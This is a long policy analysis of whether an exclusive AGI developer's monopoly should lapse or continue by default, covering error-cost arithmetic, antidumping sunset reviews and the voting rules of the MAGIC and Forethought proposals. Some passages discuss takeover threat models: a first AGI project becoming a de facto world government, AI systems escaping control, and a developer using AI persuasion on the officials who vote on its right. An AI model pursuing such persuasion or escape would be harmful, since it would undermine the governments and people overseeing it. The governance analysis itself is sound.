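Suppose the loss from continuing a harmful right, *C*, is 3 and the loss from letting a harmless one lapse, *L*, is 1. Members should then let the right lapse if the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, continuing has an expected loss of 0.6 and lapsing 0.8, so they should continue the right. At 30 per cent the losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so they should let it lapse, although it is more likely to be harmless than harmful. The holder in effect has to make members more than 75 per cent sure that the right is harmless. If the two losses are reversed, the limit rises to 75 per cent and opponents have to make members more than 75 per cent sure that the right is harmful. If the losses are equal, the limit is 50 per cent.

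A shorter term can lower the loss from wrongly continuing a right, because members can correct the mistake sooner. If a harmful right causes a loss of 0.6 a year, *C* is 3 for a five-year term and 0.6 for a one-year term. With *L* still at 1, the limit rises from 25 to about 63 per cent, so members can reasonably renew a right for one year even when they should not renew it for five.

Members can agree on the evidence and still vote differently. If they all put the chance of harm at 50 per cent, a member who thinks wrongly continuing the right is three times as bad as wrongly ending it will vote to end it, and one who thinks the reverse will vote to keep it. More evidence about the chance of harm would settle their dispute only if it moved their estimates below 25 per cent or above 75 per cent.

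People who design such rules often put the burden on the side with better information. The holder of an exclusive right usually knows its costs, accidents and plans better than the members do, and can produce the records more easily. A holder that bears the burden gains little by withholding evidence, because members can treat a gap as a reason not to renew. If its opponents bear the burden, the holder gains by disclosing as little as possible. Outsiders who want to challenge the price of a .com name, for example, have to estimate Verisign's costs from accounts that cover the whole company.

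The main objection is that the better-informed side can also shape the evidence. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one safety test. A holder that runs five independent tests has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass, and can publish only the passes. Members could reduce this problem by requiring the holder to register tests before running them, as Xiao and colleagues did with their experiments, or by sending their own inspectors.

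Iraq shows another difficulty with putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side. After Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme, few people believed its claims to have disarmed.

### Antidumping duties after five years

American antidumping duties show how a default-expire rule can affect the burden of proof. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their price at home or their cost. A government can respond with an order adding a duty to those imports, and can issue a similar countervailing duty order against subsidised goods. These orders protect domestic producers from some foreign competition but do not give them an exclusive right.

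According to the US International Trade Commission's page *Sunset Reviews*, the government must revoke an order against dumping or subsidies after five years unless two agencies make findings in favour of keeping it. The Department of Commerce must find that dumping or subsidies would probably continue or recur without the order, and the Commission must find the same about material injury to American industry. A negative finding by either agency therefore ends the order. Commerce starts each review itself, so its officials cannot preserve an order by failing to review it.

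In fiscal years 1998 to 2008 the agencies reviewed 705 orders, according to USITC figures. Commerce revoked 23.3 per cent of them, the Commission revoked 23.5 per cent, and 53.2 per cent stayed in force. USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009) gives figures up to August 2009 that show how Commerce's share changed between rounds.

| Reviews | Orders reviewed | Revoked by Commerce |
|---|---|---|
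| Orders from before 1995, first review (1998–1999) | 309 | 76 (25 per cent) |
| The same group of orders, second review (2004–2006) | 151 | 26 (17 per cent) |
| Later orders (2000–2009) | 246 | 27 (11 per cent) |

When Commerce first applied the new five-year review to the 309 orders from before 1995, it revoked a quarter of them. Under the expiry rule, Commerce must revoke an order if no American producer or other domestic party responds to the notice of review, which probably explains most of these revocations. Under a default-continue rule, the same orders could have stayed in force because nobody cared enough to end them. Commerce probably revoked a smaller share in the second review because the first had already removed many of the orders that nobody defended.

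The rule had less effect on orders with active defenders. Excluding those that Commerce revoked, about 69 per cent of the reviewed orders continued. Of the petitions for new duties between 1980 and 2008, 39 per cent succeeded, 39 per cent failed and the rest ended early or led to a suspension, so only half of those that reached a decision succeeded. An existing order seems to have an advantage over a new petition, although supporters formally have to make the case for both. The comparison is imperfect because every order under review had already passed the original test.

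One reason for this advantage is that the agencies have to predict what would happen without the duty, and opposite facts can support the same prediction. If exporters kept dumping despite the duty, they would probably continue without it. If they stopped, or left the American market, domestic producers can argue that the duty was the reason and that dumping would return. An exporter can rarely disprove this while the duty is in force.

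American producers also have more reason to take part than exporters do, because they gain directly from a duty, while exporters who have left the market may see little point in paying lawyers. Supporters of a duty can meet their burden more easily when nobody argues against them. In the third review of duties on sodium hexametaphosphate, an industrial chemical from China, one commissioner found the American response adequate and the foreign response inadequate, according to USITC. He still wanted a full review, but the Commission chose an expedited one.

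The agencies may also have been right that dumping and injury would return. In September 2024 the Commission found that revoking duties on Chinese solar cells and modules would probably lead to renewed or continued injury. The continuation rate cannot show how many such findings were correct, because nobody observes the market without the duty. Injured firms will complain if an agency wrongly ends an order, but if it wrongly continues one, many buyers each pay somewhat more and may never learn why. An agency that counts only visible mistakes will therefore underestimate *C* in the error-cost rule and continue too many orders. If the true loss is 3 from wrongful continuation and 1 from wrongful ending, but the agency treats both as 1, it will accept a chance of wrongful continuation of up to 50 per cent instead of 25.

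## Voting power in published proposals for a single AGI developer

American antidumping law specifies who must decide whether a duty continues, what they have to find, and what happens if they don't find it. The published proposals for a single AGI developer are much less complete. The 2023 paper on MAGIC, the consortium that would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI, has no rules for renewing or ending that monopoly. Forethought's 2026 plan divides up the votes and sets a deadline for replacing its first treaty, but leaves open what happens if members miss the deadline.

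### MAGIC's missing end

The body of the paper by Hausenloy and colleagues contains no time limit on the consortium's monopoly, no review date, no division of votes and no procedure for ending the monopoly. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop building if it could not prove that they were safe. But the ban on everyone else would stay in place even while the consortium was building nothing.

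The paper sets aside political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing the ban, so the lack of an end date is probably an oversight. But if governments copied the proposal into a treaty, one government could preserve the consortium's monopoly against the wishes of all the others. A treaty with no end date normally lasts until every member agrees to end it, as the NPT has since 1995.

The monopoly would consist of bans that each government imposes on cloud-computing companies within its own borders, so a country with many of the world's data centres could end the monopoly by no longer enforcing its ban, whatever the treaty's terms. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to check each other's enforcement and to stop exporting AI chips to members that don't comply. This threat would have little effect on a country that designs the chips, such as the United States.

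### Who holds the votes in Forethought's plan

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would create an organisation with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the organisation's approval. They would own shares in the organisation and vote in proportion to them.

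| Holder | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
| Countries in good standing | 10 |
| Later investors, including governments and companies | 23 |

Countries in good standing are non-members that have not trained such models without permission or attacked a member. They would receive their shares free, with half split equally among them and half split by population.

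Under the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a simple majority and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amending the treaty, but doesn't mention renewing or ending the monopoly. The members' promise not to train large models is part of the treaty, so ending that promise would presumably count as an amendment and need two-thirds of the votes.

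If every share carries a vote, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions need two-thirds, so nobody can pass one without the United States, which itself needs another 14.7 points. With all eight other founders it has 67 per cent. If the eight hold equal shares of about 1.9 points each, losing one of them leaves 65.1 per cent, and the motion fails unless another shareholder supports it. If all the founders vote together, they can overrule everyone else, even if China, which Forethought would encourage to join, buys all the shares on offer.

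The default determines how many allies the United States needs.

| What the United States wants | Default-expire | Default-continue |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the monopoly | It must win 14.7 points from other members | The monopoly continues, whatever the others want |
| To end the monopoly | The monopoly lapses, whatever the others want | It must win 14.7 points from other members |

The other members cannot renew or end the monopoly by themselves. They can block the United States only when it needs a two-thirds vote to change the default outcome, and only if members holding more than 33.3 of their 48 points refuse to vote with it.

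The United States might not need a two-thirds vote to weaken the monopoly. The draft lets the organisation change the computing limit and approve large training runs by members, and neither is listed as a major decision. With a simple majority, the United States could raise the limit until it restrained nobody. It could also approve an American company's training run, although the company would have to accept oversight to verify that its model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Other members might object that "enforcement" of the organisation's agreements is a major decision, but the draft does not settle whether setting the limit counts as enforcement.

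Forethought chose 52 per cent to make the plan acceptable to the United States, which it expects would dominate AI development under the most likely alternatives. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project from day to day, while other countries would have meaningful influence over relatively few decisions. The plan's author expects many of its details to be wrong, and small changes to them can alter the voting results. If one point moved from the United States to later investors, the nine founders would have 66 per cent and could no longer pass a major decision without outside votes.

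### Shares that do not vote

Companies and individuals could buy some of the last 23 points, but only countries would get voting rights. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds "vote share" for major decisions and does not explain how to treat shares without votes.

One method keeps the threshold at two-thirds of all shares, so non-voting shares have the same effect as permanent abstentions. If companies bought all 23 points, a motion would still need 66.7 points, but only 77 could vote. Opponents could block it with just over 10.3 points, compared with more than 33.3 if every share voted. Both renewal and termination would become harder, so more disputes would end in the default outcome.

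The other method counts only the shares that vote. If 22 or more of the 48 non-American points do not vote, the 52 American points make up at least two-thirds of the vote, and the United States can pass major decisions alone.

| Shares that vote | Total points | American share of the vote | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0 per cent | 14.7 |
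| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8 per cent | 8 |
| All except those of later investors | 77 | 67.5 per cent | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6 per cent | None |

Countries in good standing may not have votes either. The draft links votes to shares, which these countries would own, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The plan's main text gives board seats to countries that contributed more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries that receive free shares have invested nothing. If their 10 points carry no votes, the United States reaches two-thirds of the vote alone once companies have bought 12 of the 23 points for later investors.

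Unsold shares raise the same problem, because Forethought's plan is to sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of the votes if countries in good standing could vote, and 77.6 per cent if only the founders could. Under the draft's rules, it could amend the treaty by itself, including the rules on voting, as long as it held two-thirds of the votes. It would keep that share until other governments had bought more than 1 point, or more than 11 if countries in good standing had no votes.

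Forethought probably did not intend this, since one of the plan's aims is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft could avoid the problem by requiring two-thirds of all 100 points, sold or unsold, though major decisions would then be harder to pass in the early years.

### The founders' separate vote

The main text of the plan also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan but omits this condition.

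The table shows which groups could pass a motion to renew or terminate the monopoly under each version, assuming that all 100 points are voted and the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Members in favour | Votes (per cent) | Draft treaty | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67.0 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all later investors | 75.0 | Passes | Fails, with one founder in favour |
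| United States, four other founders and all later investors | 82.5 | Passes | Fails, with five founders in favour |
| United States, five other founders and all later investors | 84.4 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48.0 | Fails | Fails |

The founders' vote lets four of the smaller founders, with about 7.5 per cent of the shares, block a major decision. If these four oppose renewal and everyone else supports it, renewal passes under the draft treaty with 92.5 per cent. Under the main text it fails, and the monopoly ends if the default is expiry. If the default is continuation, the same four can preserve the monopoly when everyone else votes to end it. The smaller founders can therefore use the founders' vote to keep the default outcome, but they cannot overturn it without the United States.

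The extra condition matters most when many shares do not vote. If companies hold all 23 percentage points of shares reserved for later investors and the organisation counts only voting shares, the United States has 67.5 per cent of the vote. It could then renew or end the monopoly alone under the draft treaty, which omits the main text's requirement that five other founders agree. That requirement would be the only limit on its voting power.

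The main text also gives the founders some physical control over the project. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the organisation would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require the agreement of six. Even if the United States had voted to end the monopoly, it would then need the agreement of five other founders to use the models. The plan does not specify whether one government could use a shutdown switch alone. If it could, a founder that lost a vote on renewal could stop the developer's work without ending its exclusive right. The draft treaty contains neither safeguard.

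### A deadline with no default

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members must replace it with definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, and by 2045 at the latest.

The deadline therefore depends on when members think AGI has arrived. Forethought's definition also requires AGI to be cheaper than people at every level of expertise. An expert committee would settle the date "if necessary", but the draft does not specify who would appoint it. Since appointments are not on the list of major decisions, the United States could probably use its simple majority to choose the committee's members, and so influence when the five years began.

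Forethought's draft has no rule for what applies if members reach the deadline without an agreement. The original Intelsat treaty, on which Forethought based its plan, kept the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them, but the draft doesn't copy that clause. A government that wanted to restart its own large training runs could argue that an interim arrangement cannot outlast its deadline, while one that wanted to keep the monopoly could answer that members had promised to make new arrangements and had not agreed that the old ones would lapse. The European Court of Justice settled a similar dispute over Euratom in Case 7/71, but Forethought's draft doesn't provide for a court.

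If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep 52 per cent of the shares and members would remain bound by the limit on training. If the terms lapsed, members could train any model they liked, and it would be unclear who controlled the organisation, which would own the most capable models.

The draft also sets no voting rule for adopting the definitive arrangements. They need two-thirds of the votes if they count as an amendment, but the United States can adopt them alone if they count as an ordinary decision. If members write a new treaty instead, each government can choose whether to sign, and the treaty has to specify how many signatures bring it into force. A government that disliked the proposed terms could therefore also dispute the procedure.

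Unlike the original Intelsat treaty, the draft also sets no date by which talks must start. They might well start only after AGI exists, because the deadline is up to five years later. Another note in the Forethought series argues that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. This is one reason the series favours interim arrangements. But if that happened, other members would have to negotiate with an organisation they could no longer easily resist.

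The original Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries, so their governments had reason to expect concessions. Forethought lists other countries' comparable sources of influence over the United States before AGI exists, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips, skilled workers and access to foreign markets. These may lose value once AI can do most of the work. An earlier deadline, linked to the treaty's signature instead of AGI's arrival, would lead members to negotiate while they still had more to offer.

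### Proposals without an exclusive developer

Other proposals would not give any single body the exclusive right to develop AGI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" pool computing power, researchers and data to build their own advanced models. These are countries with substantial AI expertise that cannot afford to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The memo estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so the bridge powers could hardly enforce a monopoly.

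The blueprint does not specify voting shares, a term or a termination procedure. It recommends that member states oversee the partnership and that appointed managers be free to act quickly, and leaves the rest to the founders. The missing rules matter less than they do for MAGIC, because no ban on other developers would depend on them. If the partnership broke up, its members would have to rely on American or Chinese models or do without, and companies elsewhere would carry on.

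Another model, open global investment, would have one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. Its supporters think existing property law would be more reliable than a new international body. Investors would vote on company business but could not renew or end an exclusive right, because the model does not require one. One version would favour a single company, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips. That company's monopoly would depend on ordinary national laws and regulations, which usually continue by default. Share classes with different voting rights could also concentrate control. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes.

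The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would require companies to make AI research public, and dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. According to ITmedia's Japanese report on the scenario, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, most countries would join a consortium by 2030, and governments would relax the limits on AI from 2040 once they had confirmed that it was safe. Whoever confirmed this would control when the limits ended. The Security Council's permanent members had similar power over the oil embargo on Iraq, which could end only once they agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

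The LessWrong post *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* questions how much influence democracies other than the United States would have in this consortium, because China would object if they could outvote it. The same objection applies to Forethought's plan, in which the other members can outvote China but not the United States.

### Governments and laboratories in late 2026

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees that he saw three possible outcomes for the most advanced AI. The technology news site The Information first reported his remarks. He seemed to favour an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*, a Brazilian report.

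Sam Altman called one of the three AI endgames he outlined the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The main laboratories would merge or work through a single international consortium, which would supply its models to the participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. This is the closest of the three to an exclusive AGI developer, but the published accounts describe no voting shares, term or termination procedure. They also do not mention a ban on other developers. Without one, a merger would remove the present competitors but would not stop new ones from starting.

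In the outcome that Altman called "terrible", one company would build a self-improving AI, become far richer than its rivals and cut them off from the chips they need. This monopoly would have no founding treaty, so other companies and governments would have no renewal date or agreed vote to end it.

OpenAI plans to decide within a year which outcome to support, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). Altman also reportedly told staff that the company could not let itself fall behind its competitors, which would make it hard for OpenAI to join a consortium unless those competitors joined too.

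OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It would regulate its own industry, as the private body FINRA does for American stockbrokers. This is a smaller step than choosing a single AGI developer, because the authority would set standards for several developers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

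The US government has not moved towards an exclusive developer either. Its Superintelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has ruled out proposing new laws and has concentrated on how companies should report security breaches and AI systems that escape their control. Infobae adds that the accord technology companies signed at the White House in September has no means of enforcement.

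China's top diplomat told reporters in mid-2026 that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Such an organisation would not necessarily develop AI itself or forbid others from doing so.

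## Whether an AGI developer's exclusive right should lapse or continue by default

Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" sets a deadline but no default for whether the exclusive right lapses or continues, and the MAGIC paper sets neither. Anyone filling these gaps would first have to decide which rules would remain after a lapse. An exclusive AGI developer depends on two rules, and a treaty can end one without the other. The developer's mandate permits it to build the most capable AI, and the members' bans stop everyone else in their countries from doing the same.

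### What a lapse would permit

| What ends | Who may build the most capable AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate and the bans | Anyone | Developers may race each other |
| The mandate only | Nobody in the member countries | Members give up the benefits of new models, while other countries can carry on |
| Both, with licences in their place | Several approved bodies | Someone has to issue the licences and enforce them |

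If the bans ended and nothing else changed, the developer would keep building but lose its monopoly. The result would be close to open development, with one experienced competitor already in the field.

Forethought puts the mandate and the members' promise not to train large models into the same interim treaty, so both would end if the treaty lapsed. Under the MAGIC proposal, the bans would be national laws, which normally stay in force until a government repeals them. Open development would begin when the first government repealed its ban, and the other governments would have to decide whether to follow.

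A lapse clause also has to cover existing models. The organisation in Forethought's draft would own its models, and the end of its mandate could mean that it stops training new ones, switches off the old ones or hands them to someone else. An independent agent could hold a copy of the weights, as one already does for the .com registry's data, but the copy would be a second target for thieves.

What happens after a lapse also affects the bargaining before it. Suppose a member scores the present terms at 4 out of 10, open development at 0, a ban on everyone at 3 and licensing at 6. If refusing renewal would lead to open development, the drafter can win this member's vote with almost any terms that score above 0. The terms must score at least 3 if refusal would lead to a ban, and at least 6, which is better than the present terms, if it would lead to licensing.

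### The case for letting the right lapse

The developer might have unusual influence over the governments that vote on its future. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion the first project might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, though it calls this speculative. Under the draft treaty, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and countries in good standing would also receive a fraction, so most of the governments voting on the monopoly would be earning money from it. Those earnings are a legitimate reason to keep the right, but they make a vote for renewal weak evidence that the developer is safe.

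The developer would also control the best tools for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human persuader. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation to Save the Children by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

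The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

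Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds these systems can decide which positions the systems argue for, so suppliers may gain influence even if both sides of a dispute have equal access. An exclusive developer would be the only supplier of the best systems in the member countries, perhaps including the ones officials used to study whether to renew its exclusive right.

There are good reasons to doubt how far these results carry over to the real world. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the harder problem. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 by traditional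 methods. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 midterm campaign and had about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 86 messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

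These objections apply more to mass campaigns than to a vote among governments. The developer would need to reach only a small number of officials who already deal with it, so it could easily get their attention. But those officials vote on their governments' instructions and have time and staff to check claims, whereas the participants in the experiments were strangers paid to chat online. The evidence shows that the developer would have a strong tool, but not how well it would work on a cabinet.

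A default-expire rule makes it harder for a developer to keep its exclusive right by influencing the members who vote on it. Suppose that six of nine votes are needed either to renew or to terminate, and that the developer has three real supporters. It would have to win over three more members to renew its right, but only one to block a termination. However, the developer can time its campaign to the expiry date, and because persuasion fades, the last weeks would matter most. Members could vote twice, several months apart, though the developer could campaign again before the second vote.

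The developer would also know more than the members about its own safety. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project run by the US government and expects the technical teams working with the models to learn of new risks first. She recommends that they report at regular intervals, each time computing power rises by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Outsiders already have trouble checking such reports. In November 2026, OpenAI published scores tracking its models' progress, but the scores came from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report citing TechCrunch.

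If the right lapses unless members renew it, the developer has a reason to open its records. But the developer may not know whether its systems are safe, because new capabilities can surprise even the people who build a model, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. An honest developer might therefore be unable to prove its systems safe, and members would let a harmless right lapse for lack of evidence. Inspectors and reporting duties would reduce the gap in knowledge under either default.

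The founders would also have to write the rules before anyone knew what AGI would be like. *AGI and World Government* argues for an explicitly interim arrangement because people could design a much better permanent one after more thought and with AGI's help. It also recommends fixing each country's voting share, since a country might otherwise gain power by rapidly adding digital citizens or children raised by robots. The paper acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate to population. An expiry date would give members an occasion to correct the shares.

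Founders who cannot predict AGI are also unable to choose a good expiry date in advance. A ten-year term might end in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when a dispute would harm members most. Intelsat's founders handled their own uncertainty by setting a date for talks and letting the old terms continue. Members could ask an AGI whether to keep the developer, but its advice would not be independent if the developer owned the system.

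No voting rule helps if the developer can ignore the result. In Forethought's scenario, the first project might disarm other militaries and stop rivals from building their own systems. It could then choose whether to return power to anyone else. The default matters only while the developer is strong enough to influence a vote but too weak to ignore one. Physical controls, such as the encrypted model weights in Forethought's plan, could extend that period, and a treaty could make the founders' consent to unlocking the weights expire when the mandate does.

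### The case for letting the right continue

Letting the right lapse into open development could start the race that the monopoly was meant to prevent. Forethought values a monopoly partly for the breathing space it gives, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Competition puts a developer that pauses at a disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

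OpenAI did pause, though, so competition discourages caution but doesn't rule it out. The danger of a race also depends on the bans ending. If only the mandate ended, companies in member countries would have no reason to race, although countries outside the treaty might catch up.

Members might start preparing long before the right ended, as Graham feared governments would do if the NPT had an expiry date. If a data centre takes two years to build, a member that expects a five-year right to lapse has to begin by the end of the third year to have one ready in time. Members could do much of this work openly, because Forethought's draft lets them buy the most advanced chips and train models up to the computing limit.

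The NPT's record is mildly reassuring, since no member without nuclear weapons is known to have acquired them during the first 25 years. A permanent monopoly could also provoke countries outside it. Forethought warns that if these countries expect the project to become a world government, they may steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project militarily. An expiry date might calm them if they believed the right would really end, but it might also unsettle the members.

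Renewal votes also let members hold out for concessions, as with Brazil's demand on agriculture and the American demands over the USMCA. In Forethought's plan, shareholders whose votes the United States needed could ask for money, chips or data centres in return. Some concessions would be worth having, like the stronger reviews that members of the NPT won in 1995. A default-continue rule gives the same bargaining power to members whose votes are needed to reform or end the right, which in Euratom's fuel chapter means every government.

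Members may also be unable to correct a mistaken lapse. After a full lapse, a company could publish the weights of its own models without permission. Anyone could then copy them, and a restored monopoly could not recall the copies. The WTO could restore its ban on digital duties after two lapses because no member had imposed any in the meantime, but a lapse of a few months in an AGI developer's exclusive right might be long enough for one dangerous release.

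Concentrated power may be just as hard to undo. If one government or a small group gained control of the developer while it could dominate everyone else, no later vote would reverse it. *AGI and World Government* treats this risk of autocracy as extremely important and calls for several governments to have real control over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would also be irreversible, and that this could happen in a monopoly or in a race. The argument from irreversibility therefore doesn't favour either default without estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is.

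### When the better default changes

Under the error-cost rule, members should continue the right only while the chance that continuing is harmful stays below *L* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the loss from wrongly continuing and *L* the loss from wrongly letting it lapse. Founders can use the same rule to choose a default, as long as they estimate the chance of harm in a deadlock, because the default decides only when neither side has enough votes. In a deadlock, some members have probably found something to worry about.

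The table assumes a 40 per cent chance that continuing is harmful.

| | A race is the worse error | Entrenchment is the worse error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongly continuing (*C*) | 2 | 8 |
| Loss from wrongly letting the right lapse (*L*) | 8 | 2 |
| Highest chance of harm at which to continue | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Expected loss from continuing | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Expected loss from lapsing | 4.8 | 1.2 |
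| Better default | Continue | Expire |

Two founders who agreed on every fact about the developer would therefore choose opposite defaults whenever the chance of harm was between 20 and 80 per cent.

Which default is better can depend on what happens after the right lapses, even if beliefs about the developer stay the same. Suppose the right would lapse into licences instead of open development, and that this would cut *L* from 8 to 1 for the founder who fears a race. The highest acceptable chance of harm then falls from 80 to 33 per cent. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, continuing has an expected loss of 0.8 and lapsing has an expected loss of 0.6, so this founder should also prefer expiry.

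For a founder who fears entrenchment, *C* should include only the loss that a lapse would have avoided. If an entrenched monopoly would cause a loss of 8 and the race that replaced it a loss of 6, *C* is 2 and *L* is 6. This founder should then continue the right until the chance of harm reaches 75 per cent, even though entrenchment is the worse outcome. An expiry date is therefore much less useful to people who fear concentrated power if the lapse leads to open development.

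These numbers are invented, and nobody can reliably measure the real ones. But the calculation suggests that founders who disagree about the danger of a race should negotiate the reversion outcome before they argue about the default.

### Mixed designs

Existing proposals offer some support for letting the exclusive right lapse into licensing. Forethought's draft includes a process for approving training runs above the computing limit. A companion note in Forethought's series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially those useful for AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. The note leaves open whether developers can separate the two. If they can, a treaty could end the monopoly and make the draft's approval process the permanent rule.

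Intelsat's permanent agreement is the closest precedent, because it allowed regional satellite systems after a review. That review was only advisory, but licences for AGI would have to be binding, and the inspectorate enforcing them would have to outlast the developer's mandate. If a simple majority of shares could approve a training run, as seems to be the case in Forethought's draft, the United States could license its own companies and refuse everyone else's.

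A long delay between a refusal to renew and expiry would give members time to negotiate under the old rules, as the USMCA's ten remaining years do. Ten years is probably too long for AI, because members who had just refused to trust the developer would have to live with its monopoly during a period when the technology might change completely. Instead, the developer could stop training more capable models on the day of the refusal but keep running its existing ones for a year or two while the bans stayed in force. Comsat's six-year handover to Intelsat's own staff worked a little like this.

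One short extension by simple majority would protect the members from an accidental lapse, such as the pandemic might have caused if the NPT had needed a positive vote in 2020. Congress gave itself three more months in this way with the USA PATRIOT Act. In Forethought's plan, the majority should be five of the nine founding members, because a majority of shares would let the United States extend the right alone. The treaty would also have to limit members to one extension, because a series of six-month extensions would amount to renewal by simple majority. Even with that limit, members may treat the extended date as the real deadline.

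Another option is to raise the voting threshold with each renewal, which would make it harder to renew routinely, as happened with the UN sanctions on Liberia. The next table assumes nine members, five-year terms and an 80 per cent chance that each member supports each renewal, independently of the others.

| Year | Votes needed | Chance that this renewal passes | Chance that the right survives to the next term |
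|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 98 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 10 | 6 | 91 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 15 | 7 | 74 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 20 | 8 | 44 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 25 | 9 | 13 per cent | 4 per cent |

If five votes were enough every time, the right would have a 91 per cent chance of surviving all five renewals. The rising threshold is therefore close to a fixed end date that popular rights can postpone. By the fifth renewal, any one member could end the right, as in the WTO, and could demand a lot in return for its vote. The later votes might also come after AGI had arrived, when the developer's influence would be greatest but a race would be most dangerous. This design would therefore work better if the right lapsed into licences than if it lapsed into open development.

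Intelsat's interim agreement lowered the voting threshold for certain decisions after sixty days, which mainly helped the dominant member. According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously, so the voting rule probably had its effect in the bargaining beforehand. If the threshold for renewal also fell over time, the developer's supporters would have a reason to wait.

Forethought's draft gives companies no votes, so the developer could not vote on renewing its own right. Keeping the developer's staff from drafting the renewal may matter more, because the drafter can ask for any terms that members prefer to letting the right lapse.

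Excluding the dominant member from the vote is harder. The five nuclear-weapon states had no veto over the NPT's extension in 1995, but they could vote on it. Without the United States, the other shareholders in Forethought's plan would have 48 points, and a two-thirds decision would need 32. If every share voted, later investors and countries in good standing would hold 33, enough to renew or end the monopoly even if all eight smaller founders objected. If companies owned all the later investors' shares and only voting shares counted, the eight founders would have 15 of 25 points and would need less than 2 more for a two-thirds majority.

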